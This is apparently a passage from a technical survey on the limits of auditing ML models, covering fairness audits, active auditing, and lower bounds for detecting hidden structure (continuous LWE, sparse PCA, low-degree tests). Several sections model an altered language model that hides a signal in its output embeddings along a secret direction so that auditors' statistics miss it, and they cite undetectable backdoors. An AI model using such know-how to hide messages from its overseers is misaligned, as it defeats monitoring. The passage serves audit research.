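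The hard cases also change with $d$. As features are added, the bands get narrower and the worst group's score falls toward zero. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the score eventually drops below $\varepsilon$, and an auditor allowed that much error may then call the banded lender fair. The scheme can therefore meet its guarantee without telling the two lenders apart.

The error in the theorem shrinks very slowly. With a million features, $1/\sqrt{\ln d}$ is still 0.27, which is above the maximum possible score for any group, 0.25. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no figure for an audit of 50 or 500 features. It does rule out a general method that stays fast and becomes more accurate as features are added.

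Unlike the bounds on statistical queries, these results apply to an auditor with sample access, who can run any polynomial-time computation on the individual records. Such an auditor can find a noiseless parity by Gaussian elimination, but no comparably efficient method exists here unless LWE is easier than cryptographers believe. Publishing the full records instead of averages would therefore not solve the problem, although on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for an auditor with unlimited computing time.

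The theorems also leave some practical questions open. A court is more likely to care about a group described by a few attributes than one described by a weighted sum of 50. Hsu and colleagues call descriptions that use few attributes more natural for auditing and suggest they may allow better guarantees in well-behaved populations.

### Short lists of groups

Many audits involve few enough groups to check them all. Kearns and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules, which protected combinations of eight traits, including race, sex and religious affiliation. If each trait is treated as yes-or-no, and a group's description can leave traits out, there are 6,561 descriptions. For every group, about 62,400 records are enough to estimate the share of all people who both belong to it and were accepted to within one percentage point, with a 5% risk that any of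 the estimates is off by more. A computer can do the arithmetic almost instantly.

Weighting by group size can also shorten the list. Suppose a lender accepts half of all applicants, and each of 40 attributes is independently present in half of them. No group's acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 50 points, so a group with a size-weighted score of at least 0.05 must contain at least a tenth of the population. Each attribute in a group's description halves its size, so the description can have at most three. That leaves 82,240 groups, which is easy to enumerate. If the attributes are correlated, however, a long description may still fit a large group, so auditors can't safely limit the search to three attributes.

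The drawback is that the audit misses discrimination against smaller groups. A group defined by eight independent attributes contains 0.4% of the population and can't score above 0.002 with this lender, even if the lender rejects every member. An auditor who can choose the inputs can avoid this problem for any listed group by submitting only applicants from that group. About 18,400 applicants are enough to estimate the group's acceptance rate to within one percentage point, however rare the group is among real applicants.

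### Choosing the applicants

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied how much further an auditor can reduce the number of queries by choosing the inputs. Their auditor knows the population and the type of model the company uses, and wants to estimate the gap between two listed groups' acceptance rates to within $\varepsilon$. Testing random applicants takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. If the model is a weighted sum with a cutoff and each group's $d$ features follow bell curves, choosing the inputs lowers this to about $\min(d, 1/\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang proved that no method can do substantially better.

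The method locates the model's boundary. Suppose a group's features are independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The auditor first submits an applicant with all features at zero, then changes one feature at a time and uses binary search to find where the decision flips. If the flips occur at distances $m_1,\dots,m_d$, the distance from the origin to the boundary is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/m_1^2+\dots+1/m_d^2}} .$$

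If the model's decision flips at 1.5 on one feature and at 2 on the other, $r$ is 1.2. A standard bell curve has 88.5% of its area below 1.2, so if the model accepted the first applicant, it accepts 88.5% of the group. For ten features and an accuracy of one percentage point, Yan and Zhang's formula gives about 250 queries per group, compared with about 18,400 for random sampling.

An auditor who can choose the inputs could also detect the banded lender. The auditor could increase one feature steadily and count how often the decision flips. The more weight the lender gives that feature, the faster the applicant crosses from band to band, and the more often the decision flips. The hardness results don't cover this auditor, because they assume that applicants arrive at random.

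A company could also pass an audit and then switch to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would remain accurate after any such switch. Such an audit can require far more queries. In one of their examples, where the model may treat each of a group's $n$ members in any way, a constant number of random queries is enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points, however large $n$ is. Making that estimate manipulation-proof requires querying the model about roughly half of the group.

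Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extend active auditing to any number $k$ of listed groups. Each query consists of one person from each group, and the company reveals only how its decisions on them differ. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the answer is +1, 0 or −1. The average answer equals the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, however the auditor pairs people. Hiding the individual decisions helps protect the company's model from being copied. Ajarra and Basu show that choosing a limited set of such queries that would identify the model is an NP-complete problem, so no efficient method is known.

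Their auditor learns the pattern of differences between groups, which they call a bias probe. For small $\varepsilon$ and a small chance of failure, the number of queries it needs is at least of order

$$\max\Big\{\min\big(\mathfrak{s}_k,\ \tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\big),\ \mathrm{DS}_k\Big\} .$$

Here $\mathfrak{s}_k$ measures how easily a model of the assumed type can change its answer to one query while leaving the others alone, and $\mathrm{DS}_k$ measures how varied the possible patterns are. The algorithm uses at most on the order of $\mathrm{DS}_k/\varepsilon$ queries, plus a small term for the chance of failure. For simple models this can be far fewer than the $k/\varepsilon^2$ queries used by random sampling. A modified version still works if the company falsifies some answers to hide bias, as long as it falsifies each one with a probability below one half.

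A bias probe can also show how the gap between listed groups varies with one other feature. Suppose an auditor of the made-up company lists only the two races, but the records include sex. The overall gap is zero, but among women the company hires every white applicant and no Black ones, and among men it does the opposite. A probe for sex would reveal this discrimination. If the company's rule were instead a parity of race, sex and a third attribute, such as being over 40, probes for one feature at a time would show no gap.

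## A hidden direction in otherwise ordinary outputs

To compare thousands of a language model's text responses statistically, an auditor can convert each one into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and treat it as a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Suppose the clean model's points form a standard Gaussian cloud. Along every direction they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their positions along perpendicular directions are independent. The altered model's cloud is the same except along one secret direction $v$, where the points follow a different distribution $A$. The direction mixes all 1,000 numbers, so no single coordinate looks odd.

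Statisticians call the search for such a direction non-Gaussian component analysis. In $n$ dimensions, the altered model's outputs have the density

$$P_v(x) = A(v\cdot x)\;\frac{e^{-\|x-(v\cdot x)v\|^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{(n-1)/2}},$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $v\cdot x$ is the position of $x$ along $v$. The auditor knows $A$ but not $v$.

This is an idealization. An auditor can shift and rescale real embeddings so that every direction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but that doesn't make them Gaussian. A real change in behavior would probably also affect several directions at once.

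### Two layers in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose the altered model encodes a hidden yes-or-no signal in every response by shifting the response's embedding to one side or the other along $v$. Along this direction, half of the embeddings cluster around +0.954 and half around −0.954, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the full 1,000-dimensional space, the clusters form two thin parallel layers.

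An auditor who knew $v$ could detect the signal from a few dozen responses, because the clean model puts 23.6% of its points within 0.3 of the middle and the altered model puts only 1.5% there.

An auditor who doesn't know $v$ would probably start with simple averages. The averages of the 1,000 coordinates give the cloud's mean along every direction, and the averages of the 500,500 products of two coordinates give its variance. Neither reveals the layers, because their positions were chosen to have mean 0 and variance 1. The third moment (the average cube) is 0 for both models because both distributions are symmetric. The models first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1.34 along $v$ instead of 3. To find this difference coordinate by coordinate, the auditor would have to average about 42 billion products of four coordinates, and the alteration typically changes each average by less than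 two millionths.

Testing random directions doesn't help much either. If a direction $v'$ has inner product $t$ with $v$, then

$$v'\cdot x = t\,(v\cdot x) + \sqrt{1-t^2}\;g,$$

where $g$ is independent Gaussian noise. The noise blurs the layers, and the gap in the fourth moment shrinks by a factor of $t^4$. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, so the auditor would have to distinguish a fourth moment of 3 from one of 2.999998.

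Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this blurring into a general bound. Let $G$ be the clean density. The correlation of two alternatives measures how far they depart from $G$ in the same places:

$$\rho(v,v') = \mathbf{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\left(\frac{P_v(x)}{G(x)}-1\right)\left(\frac{P_{v'}(x)}{G(x)}-1\right)\right].$$

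If the first $m$ moments of $A$ match those of the bell curve, then

$$|\rho(v,v')| \le |\langle v,v'\rangle|^{m+1}\,\chi^2(A).$$

The constant $\chi^2(A)$ is the correlation of an alternative with itself, and for the two layers it is about 0.94. The proof of the bound uses Hermite polynomials to split the difference between $A$ and the bell curve into components of order 1, 2, 3 and so on. Blurring shrinks the component of order $k$ by a factor of $t^k$. Matching the first $m$ moments removes the first $m$ components, so the rest shrink by at least a factor of $t^{m+1}$. The two layers match three moments, so the correlation for a typical pair of directions is at most about one in a million.

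### What this costs an auditor who sees averages

For a score $q$ between 0 and 1, the alteration changes the average by

$$\mathbf{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\left(q(x)-\tfrac12\right)\left(\frac{P_v(x)}{G(x)}-1\right)\right].$$

Subtracting ½ makes no difference because the second factor averages to zero. Now take any set of directions for which the average score rises by more than $\tau$. Averaging over the set and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

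$$\tau < \tfrac12\sqrt{\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the mean correlation between pairs of directions in the set. A query can detect many directions at once only if their alterations resemble one another.

The average of $\langle v,v'\rangle^4$ over all directions is $3/(n(n+2))$, or about three in a million. This is higher than the value for a typical pair because some pairs lie closer together. The inequality then implies that no single query can have its average raised by more than 0.00084 for every direction at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring an average that precisely takes about 2.6 million samples.

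An auditor with less precise answers has to use queries that each cover a small patch of directions. The closer together the directions in a patch are, the larger the shift a query can produce, but small patches leave many more to check. If the oracle gives the clean average whenever the tolerance allows, the number of queries needed to be sure of detecting the two layers is at least

| Tolerance | Queries |
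|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 billion |
| 0.05 | $10^{22}$ |

For larger $n$, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when $m$ moments are matched, an auditor needs either a number of queries that grows exponentially in a power of $n$, or a tolerance as small as roughly $n^{-(m+1)/4}$. Estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ samples, so the second option requires about $n^{(m+1)/2}$ samples, which is a million when $n$ = 1,000 and $m$ = 3.

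One simple query that comes fairly close to this limit asks what share of points have a squared length within one standard deviation of the mean. The squared length of a clean point averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 44.7. The layers leave the mean unchanged but make the squared length slightly less variable, whatever the direction $v$, so the share rises by about 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who asks only for that share, with a tolerance below 0.0001, can detect the alteration without learning $v$. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 180 million samples are enough to estimate the share this precisely.

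More layers can match more moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that $k$ suitably placed layers match the first $2k-1$ moments. For example, three layers match five moments if two-thirds of the points lie at 0 and one-sixth lie at each of ±1.73. (Layers with some thickness have to sit slightly closer together.) Ignoring constants, the number of samples needed is then about $n^k$, which for $n = 1{,}000$ is a billion with three layers and a trillion with four.

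### The cost with individual outputs

An auditor with sample access and unlimited computing time needs far fewer outputs. The auditor could project the outputs onto every direction in a fine grid and look for the layers. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, note that the number of samples needed is usually only proportional to the number of dimensions. For the two layers, that means thousands of outputs rather than millions. The 2016 paper also shows that no test can succeed with many fewer.

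The search is infeasible, however, because any grid that has a candidate within 26 degrees of every direction in 1,000 dimensions contains more than $10^{360}$ candidates.

Efficient methods have needed more data. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, report that the best earlier efficient algorithms for two layers of zero thickness took about $n^2$ samples, again a million. When $m$ moments match, a general method estimates the moments of order $m+1$ from roughly $n^{m+1}$ samples. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls this kind of difference a statistical-computational gap. In this gap, there are enough samples to solve the problem in principle, but fewer than known efficient algorithms need, and the problem is apparently hard.

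A gap of this kind may exist only because nobody has found the right algorithm. The bound on queries can't rule that out, because it applies only to algorithms that use averages. For a version of the problem with many evenly spaced layers, there is evidence that the gap holds for all efficient algorithms.

### Gaussian pancakes

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version of learning with errors (LWE) in which the equations involve real numbers. In ordinary LWE, the results of the equations wrap around at some whole number, as hours do on a clock. In continuous LWE, each sample is a Gaussian vector $y$ together with the number

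$$z = \gamma\,\langle y,w\rangle + \text{noise} \pmod 1,$$

where $w$ is a secret direction. As $y$ moves along $w$, $z$ climbs from 0 to 1 and starts again, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it repeat more often. The lender with alternating bands in the section on discrimination hides its secret weights in a similar way.

If the auditor keeps only the vectors for which $z$ is close to 0, they form a stack of parallel layers. Each layer is thin along $w$ and has the usual spread in all other directions, so researchers call them Gaussian pancakes. In Bruna and colleagues' units, the layers are about $1/\gamma$ apart and $\beta/\gamma$ thick, where $\beta$ is the width of the noise. The auditor has to distinguish this stack from an ordinary Gaussian cloud.

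Simple statistics work better when the layers are farther apart. If the layers have zero thickness and one is at the center, a spacing of 2.5 standard deviations halves the variance along the secret direction. A spacing of 1.25 changes the variance by less than 0.02%, and a spacing of 0.84 changes it by about 6 parts in 100 billion. Bruna and colleagues use the variance to detect widely spaced layers, but their method needs time and data that grow exponentially with $\gamma^2$.

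They prove that the problem is hard when $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$ and the layers are not too thin. In 1,000 dimensions, this means the layers are at most 0.04 standard deviations apart. Under these conditions, an auditor limited to statistical queries would need exponentially many queries, even with a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. For auditors who see individual samples, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

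A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, like a slanted grid in many dimensions. A standard problem is to find a short vector in the lattice when the fixed vectors are long and nearly parallel. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do this for every lattice, even approximately and even on a quantum computer.

Anyone who could find the pancakes' secret direction could use that ability to attack lattices. Every lattice $L$ has a dual, which contains the points whose inner product with every point of $L$ is a whole number. Suppose an attacker has a point $u+w$, where $u$ is in the dual and $w$ is a small unknown offset, and wants to find $w$. The attacker draws random points $y$ from $L$ and computes

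$$\langle y,\,u+w\rangle = \langle y,w\rangle \pmod 1 .$$

The term $\langle y,u\rangle$ disappears because it is a whole number. Adding a little noise to each $y$ and its result, then rescaling, turns the pair into a continuous-LWE sample whose secret direction is that of $w$. The attacker has made these samples without knowing the secret, and an algorithm for continuous LWE would find it. A quantum procedure then uses offsets like $w$ to produce shorter lattice points, and repeating the process eventually gives points short enough to solve the original problem.

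The attack works on any lattice, including the hardest, so the auditor's problem is hard for a randomly chosen secret direction unless lattice problems are easy on every lattice. A proof of worst-case hardness alone would not rule out that nearly all random directions are easy to find.

*Continuous LWE* relies on a quantum attack, so its conclusion could fail if lattice problems are easy for quantum computers but hard for ordinary ones. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) avoids this problem by converting ordinary LWE samples into continuous ones without a quantum computer. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) reports that this conversion also covers more widely spaced layers. If LWE is sub-exponentially hard, $\gamma$ only has to be slightly larger than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. The same paper notes that the problem remains intractable however many samples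 the auditor has. By contrast, an auditor with enough outputs can find the two-layer signal efficiently.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the hardness of continuous LWE to hide a backdoor even from auditors who have the model's weights.

### When the layers are exact

The hardness proofs need layers with some thickness. If the layers have none, an auditor can find the secret direction efficiently. Zadik and colleagues proved that in $n$ dimensions, $n+1$ samples are enough for equally spaced layers, including the two-layer case. In 1,000 dimensions, that means 1,001 outputs, compared with the million that earlier efficient methods needed. Zadik and colleagues also show that with $n-1$ samples, no method can recover the direction exactly with a probability above one half, however much computing time it has.

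A small example in two dimensions shows how the method works. Suppose that the layers lie at whole numbers along $v$, and that the auditor sees the points (0.2, 1.1), (−1.4, −0.2) and (1.44, 1.42). Any three vectors in a plane satisfy a linear relation, and for these it is

$$-1.7\,x_1 + 1.3\,x_2 + 1.5\,x_3 = 0 .$$

The positions of the three points along $v$ must satisfy the same relation. They are also whole numbers $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$, so

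$$-1.7\,k_1 + 1.3\,k_2 + 1.5\,k_3 = 0 .$$

The smallest whole-number solution is 1, −1 and 2, or the same numbers with their signs reversed. These numbers give each point's position along $v$, so the auditor can solve $v\cdot x_1 = 1$ and $v\cdot x_2 = -1$ to get $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The auditor can then check this result against another output, whose position along $v$ must also be a whole number, which would almost never be true of a point from the clean model.

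With 1,001 points, trying all combinations of whole numbers would take far too long, so the auditor uses the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982 for finding fairly short vectors in lattices. The vector it returns may be exponentially longer than the shortest one, but that is good enough here because, with exact data, any false solution would involve much larger numbers than the true one.

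Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a similar algorithm. It did not contradict the known bound on statistical queries, because that bound contains the constant $\chi^2(A)$, which is infinite for layers of zero thickness and makes the bound vacuous for them. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) later removed the constant and proved a similar bound from moment matching alone. For exact layers that match many moments, an auditor who sees only averages therefore provably needs either extremely precise answers or exponentially many queries, but an auditor with a number of individual outputs proportional to $n$ can find the same direction in polynomial time.

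A lower bound on statistical queries therefore shows that tests based on averages fail, but other efficient tests may still succeed. Gaussian elimination was already known to succeed on noiseless parities. Exact layers are a second case, where low-degree tests (covered in the next section) also need far more data than LLL.

Like Gaussian elimination, the LLL method fails when there is noise. It relies on exact arithmetic relations among the samples, and a small error in each position can make a false relation fit as well as the true one. Diakonikolas and Kane use $2n$ samples to tolerate some thickness, but only an amount exponentially small in $n$. They don't specify the constant in the exponent, but if the limit were $2^{-n}$, it would be about $10^{-301}$ in 1,000 dimensions. Computers usually store numbers to 16 digits or fewer, so rounding the embeddings would make the method fail.

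A language model would also have to choose words whose embeddings fell on a layer with the same precision. Any signal it could realistically hide in text would have thicker layers. If there are only two layers, efficient methods can still find the signal from enough outputs, but if the layers are closely spaced, the lattice-based hardness results apply.

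## A weak signal in a few of many measurements

The layers in the last section were hard to find because their mean and variance matched the clean model's. An alteration that changes a variance can also be hard to find if the change is small and involves only a few of many measurements. Suppose an auditor records $d$ = 10,000 measurements of every output, such as its length, its share of hedging words and the scores of several thousand small classifiers. The auditor has transformed the measurements so that, for the clean model, they are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the altered model, $k$ = 20 of them also vary together very slightly, and the auditor doesn't know which 20.

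The clean model's covariance matrix is the identity $I$, and the altered model's is

$$I + \theta\, v v^{\mathsf T},$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 with $k$ entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$ and zeros everywhere else. Along the direction $v$, the variance rises from 1 to $1+\theta$. But each of the 20 measurements has a variance of only $1+\theta/k$, and any two of them have a covariance of $\pm\theta/k$. If $\theta$ is 0.1, the single variances are 1.005 and the correlations are about 0.005. Statisticians call the search for $v$ sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA.

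An auditor who knew $v$ could compute $v\cdot x$ for each output and estimate the variance of these values. With 3,200 outputs and a $\theta$ of 0.1, the estimate would be four standard errors above 1.

### Three tests

An auditor who doesn't know $v$ could in principle try every possibility. There are about $4\times10^{61}$ sets of 20 measurements and 524,288 patterns of signs for each, which makes roughly $10^{67}$ candidates, too many for any computer to check. With $t$ = 100,000 outputs, the variance estimate for one candidate is typically off by 0.0045. The largest error among all the candidates is up to 18 times that, so a completed search could detect a $\theta$ of about 0.08.

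A test that needs much less computation checks each of the 10,000 variances separately and flags the model if the largest is too high. Far fewer candidates can be high by chance, but the test captures only a twentieth of the signal. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects a $\theta$ of 0.25 about two-thirds of the time.

The auditor can also compute the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which is the highest variance along any direction. A computer does this quickly, but with so many directions, chance alone produces one with a variance of about 1.73. If $\theta$ is below $\sqrt{d/t}$, the largest eigenvalue is the same as would be expected by chance. Wein notes that this threshold, known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, is exact.

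| Test | Smallest detectable $\theta$, up to constants | With these numbers | Outputs needed for $\theta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $\sqrt{k\ln d/t}$ | 0.04 | 18,400 |
| Single variances | $k\sqrt{\ln d/t}$ | 0.19 | 368,000 |
| Top eigenvalue | $\sqrt{d/t}$ | 0.32 | 1,000,000 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, which is why the table gives 0.04 for exhaustive search instead of 0.08. Exhaustive search can detect signals between about 0.04 and 0.19, but no known efficient test can. If more than about 33 measurements varied together, the top eigenvalue would be a better test than the single variances.

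Covariance thresholding combines the two efficient tests. It sets the small entries of the sample covariance matrix to zero and computes the top eigenvector of what remains. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) describes it as still the best known polynomial-time algorithm, but it too needs on the order of $k^2\ln d$ outputs for a fixed $\theta$. It also relies on the clean measurements being uncorrelated, which real ones rarely are. For any number of outputs above that level, *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) constructs a covariance matrix of a different form for which the method returns a direction at right angles to the true one at least half the time.

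An auditor with more computing time can detect some of the signals in the gap by searching for groups of $\ell$ measurements out of the 20. The threshold then falls to about $k\sqrt{\ln d/(\ell t)}$. Searching for pairs lowers it from 0.19 to 0.14 and requires checking only 100 million pairs, counting signs. Halving the original threshold requires groups of four, and there are about $3\times10^{15}$ of those. Wein calls this a smooth tradeoff between signal strength and running time. "No efficient test" therefore means that no known method closes the gap in polynomial time as $k$ and $d$ grow, and there is no sharp boundary for any particular audit.

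With more data, the single-variance test can also match exhaustive search, but it needs $k$ times as many outputs, which is 20 times as many here. An auditor who can query the model freely may be able to collect the 368,000 outputs required, but one with a fixed log of 20,000 cannot.

### Scoring polynomial tests

Nobody can prove that every efficient test fails in the gap, so researchers prove that a large class of tests fails. One such class is the low-degree tests, each of which computes a single low-degree polynomial in all the measurements of all the outputs. For example, the sum of all the squared measurements has degree 2. The sum of the squared inner products of all pairs of outputs has degree 4, and it compares outputs with one another, which a statistical query can't do.

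Polynomials can also imitate the eigenvalue test. The sum of the $q$th powers of a matrix's eigenvalues is a polynomial in its entries, and for large $q$ the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum. If the alteration produces an eigenvalue 10% above all the others, $q = 97$ is enough, because $1.1^{97}$ is more than 10,000. Each entry of the covariance matrix has degree 2, so the polynomial has degree 194. The required degree grows only as $\log d$, so researchers usually count degrees up to about $\log d$ as low.

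The low-degree advantage measures the best that any such polynomial can do:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{D} = \max_{\deg f \le D}\ \frac{\mathbf{E}_{\text{altered}}[f]-\mathbf{E}_{\text{clean}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{clean}}[f]}} .$$

The altered model's average is over both the random choice of $v$ and the outputs. The advantage is the largest gap between the two averages, in units of the clean model's standard deviation.

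If the averages of $f$ under the two models differ by 20 of either model's standard deviations, a threshold halfway between them gives the wrong answer at most 1% of the time, by Chebyshev's inequality. For this argument to show that errors shrink to zero as the problem grows, the gap in standard deviations must grow without limit, a condition called strong separation. If the advantage at degree $D$ stays below a fixed number, no polynomial of degree up to $D$ can achieve strong separation, because the advantage is the maximum over all of them. This applies to the eigenvalue test whenever its polynomial has degree at most $D$, and to every polynomial that compares pairs or triples of outputs.

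Skeja, Gutiérrez Espinoza and colleagues (2026) recall a stronger conclusion in *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing*: if the advantage tends to zero, no polynomial achieves even weak separation, which would let the auditor do better than guessing. Their own work covers a case closer to a real audit, where the clean model also has hidden groups and the tester has to work out how many there are. With the total signal held fixed, low-degree tests need the same strength to tell 1 group from 100 as to tell 99 from 100.

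Two models can also give $f$ the same average but a different spread, and a threshold on $f$ might then tell them apart. The average of $f^2$ would differ between the models, but $f^2$ has twice the degree. Even if many powers of $f$ have matching averages, the distributions of $f$ may still differ. For example, the two-layer distribution differs from a bell curve with the same first three moments. Wein calls ruling out every threshold test on low-degree polynomials an important open question, but knows of no natural problem where such a test succeeds and separation fails.

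### The advantage in sparse PCA

A formula that Brennan and colleagues use for sparse PCA makes it possible to work out the advantage in the example. It compares two independent random choices of the secret direction, $v$ and $v'$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_D^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{D/2} \frac{1}{j!}\left(\frac{t\theta^2}{2}\right)^{j}\mathbf{E}\big[(v\cdot v')^{2j}\big].$$

Two random sets of 20 measurements out of 10,000 have none in common 96% of the time. When they don't overlap, $v\cdot v'$ is zero and the pair adds nothing, so the sum stays small at low degrees. For a $\theta$ of 0.1, the advantage is 0.22 at degree 2, 0.29 at degree 4 and about 0.5 at degree 20. The degree-2 advantage is that of the sum of all the variances, which rises by 0.1 against a standard deviation of 0.45.

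Higher powers of $v\cdot v'$ give more weight to the rare pairs with several measurements in common, and by degree 40 the advantage is well above 1. The signal is in the data, so some polynomial of high enough degree must detect it. But a general polynomial of degree 40 in a billion numbers has more than $10^{300}$ terms.

Brennan and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. When $k$ is somewhat below $\sqrt{d}$, the advantage of low-degree tests stays bounded unless the auditor has about $k^2/\theta^2$ outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The single-variance test needs about that many, so no low-degree test does much better.

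Wein reports a matching result for larger $k$, when the number of outputs is proportional to $d$ and $\theta$ is below the eigenvalue threshold. No polynomial of degree much below $k^2/d$ achieves strong separation, and the best known algorithms take time roughly exponential in $k^2/d$. If 1,000 of 10,000 measurements varied together, $k^2/d$ would be 100.

### Averages and polynomials have nearly equal power

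Brennan and colleagues proved that statistical queries and low-degree tests are almost equally powerful for a wide range of problems. A statistical query applies a score of any form to one output at a time, while a low-degree test combines outputs using low-degree polynomials.

The theorem has two directions. Let $r$ be a small even number, typically on the order of $\log m$. If an auditor can solve the problem with far fewer than $2^{r/2}$ queries to VSTAT($m/3$), then some polynomial of degree at most $r^2$ in $4rm$ samples has an advantage above 1. Conversely, if a polynomial of degree $r$ in $m$ samples has an advantage above 1, then statistical dimension, the standard technique for proving SQ lower bounds, can't prove a lower bound much above $2^{O(r)}$ queries.

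The converse does not provide an actual set of queries. Brennan and colleagues mention random constraint problems in which low-degree tests succeed with apparently too few samples for any feasible set of statistical queries. Low-degree tests are therefore at least as powerful as statistical queries, and sometimes more powerful.

The two methods agree because both depend on the correlation $\rho(v,v')$ between two alternatives. SQ bounds like those in the last section depend on the average $\rho$ among the most similar pairs. With $m$ samples, the correlation between the full datasets is $(1+\rho)^m-1$, so the advantage depends on the averages of $\rho$ and its powers. If very similar pairs are rare enough, both quantities stay small.

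Brennan and colleagues combined the theorem's method with their bound on the advantage to obtain an SQ lower bound for sparse PCA. If $m$ is below $k^2/\theta^2$ by a large enough logarithmic factor, the required number of queries to VSTAT($m$) grows faster than any polynomial. Above that level, the single-variance test needs only $d$ averages.

In this problem, an auditor who gets only averages is at little disadvantage. Individual outputs would only add the ability to run tests that compare them, and no known efficient test of that kind needs substantially less data. For a noiseless parity, by contrast, 50 individual decisions were enough, while even 100 million averages were not.

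### A query that nobody can compute

The theorem requires a condition that Brennan and colleagues call niceness: a few samples must not contain evidence that is detectable only with a very complicated function. More exactly, if a function of $r$ samples is uncorrelated, under the clean model, with every function that has degree at most $r$ in at least one of those samples, then its average must not differ between the two models by more than $m^{-r/2}/4$ times its standard deviation.

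The planted clique problem, which asks whether somebody has added a clique to a random graph, shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the graph has $n$ vertices and each pair is joined with probability one half. Cliques larger than about $2\log_2 n$ almost never arise by chance, so in a graph with 10,000 vertices, a clique of 30 would be proof that somebody added one.

Finding a planted clique is harder. The simplest efficient test counts edges. A planted clique of 300 vertices adds about 22,400 edges, more than six times the standard deviation of the total. A clique of 100 adds about 2,500, less than one standard deviation. According to Wein, researchers have found no polynomial-time method for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$, which is 100 here, despite decades of work, and the methods that work at about that size get slower as the clique shrinks.

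Yet a single query that scores the whole graph by whether it contains a clique of size 30 is enough to detect the planted clique, even with an oracle as imprecise as VSTAT(4). Computing that score by brute force would require checking more than $10^{87}$ sets of vertices. Low-degree tests fail here, because no polynomial of degree much less than $(\log n)^2$ can detect a planted clique smaller than about $\sqrt n$.

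The number of queries measures difficulty only if each sample reveals very little. In sparse PCA, one sample reveals almost nothing, so the auditor has to combine thousands. In planted clique, all the difficulty is in analyzing a single sample, which the statistical query (SQ) model does not count.

Adding noise usually makes a problem nice. Brennan and colleagues replace a random share of each sample's entries with fresh draws from the clean distribution. This removes nearly all the signal from complicated functions that depend on many entries at once, but little from simple ones. They also show how to spread a clique over many samples. The tester gets 100 graphs with edge probability $0.5^{1/100}$, or about 0.993, instead of one graph with edge probability 1/2, and all 100 have a clique planted on the same vertices. Keeping only the edges that appear in every graph gives back the original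 problem. But each graph is so dense that it contains large cliques even without a planted one, so the score that worked before is now 1 almost every time.

Whether a gap exists depends on the shape of the hidden structure. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies a version in which every pair of vertices has a noisy score, and the alteration raises the scores of some pairs by $\mu$. An auditor might get such scores by measuring how similarly a model treats each pair of customers. If the raised pairs form a clique of 50 among 10,000 vertices, exhaustive search needs a $\mu$ of about 0.14 and known efficient tests need about 1, ignoring small factors. If they form a path, a cycle or a star (one vertex joined to many others), efficient tests do as well as exhaustive search.

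Planted clique also provides separate evidence that the gap in sparse PCA is real. Researchers have shown how to turn clique problems into sparse PCA problems, so a fast test for weak sparse signals would also find small cliques. Wein calls hardness results based on planted clique perhaps the "gold standard" in this field, because they rest on a single well-studied assumption.

### The low-degree conjecture

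The low-degree method has a good record. Wein lists dozens of problems, including community detection and several kinds of hidden matrix and tensor, in which low-degree tests start to fail at the same point as the best known efficient algorithms. In a 2018 PhD thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured from this pattern that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two distributions apart if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above $\log n$.

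Hopkins attached three conditions. The entries of the clean data must be independent, relabelling the underlying items (such as the vertices of a graph) must not change the distribution of the altered data, and noise must replace a small constant share of the altered data's entries. The noise condition excludes Gaussian elimination on exact parities and lattice reduction on exact layers, which both beat low-degree tests but fail when the data are noisy. The relabelling condition excludes tests that exploit a few special positions in the data.

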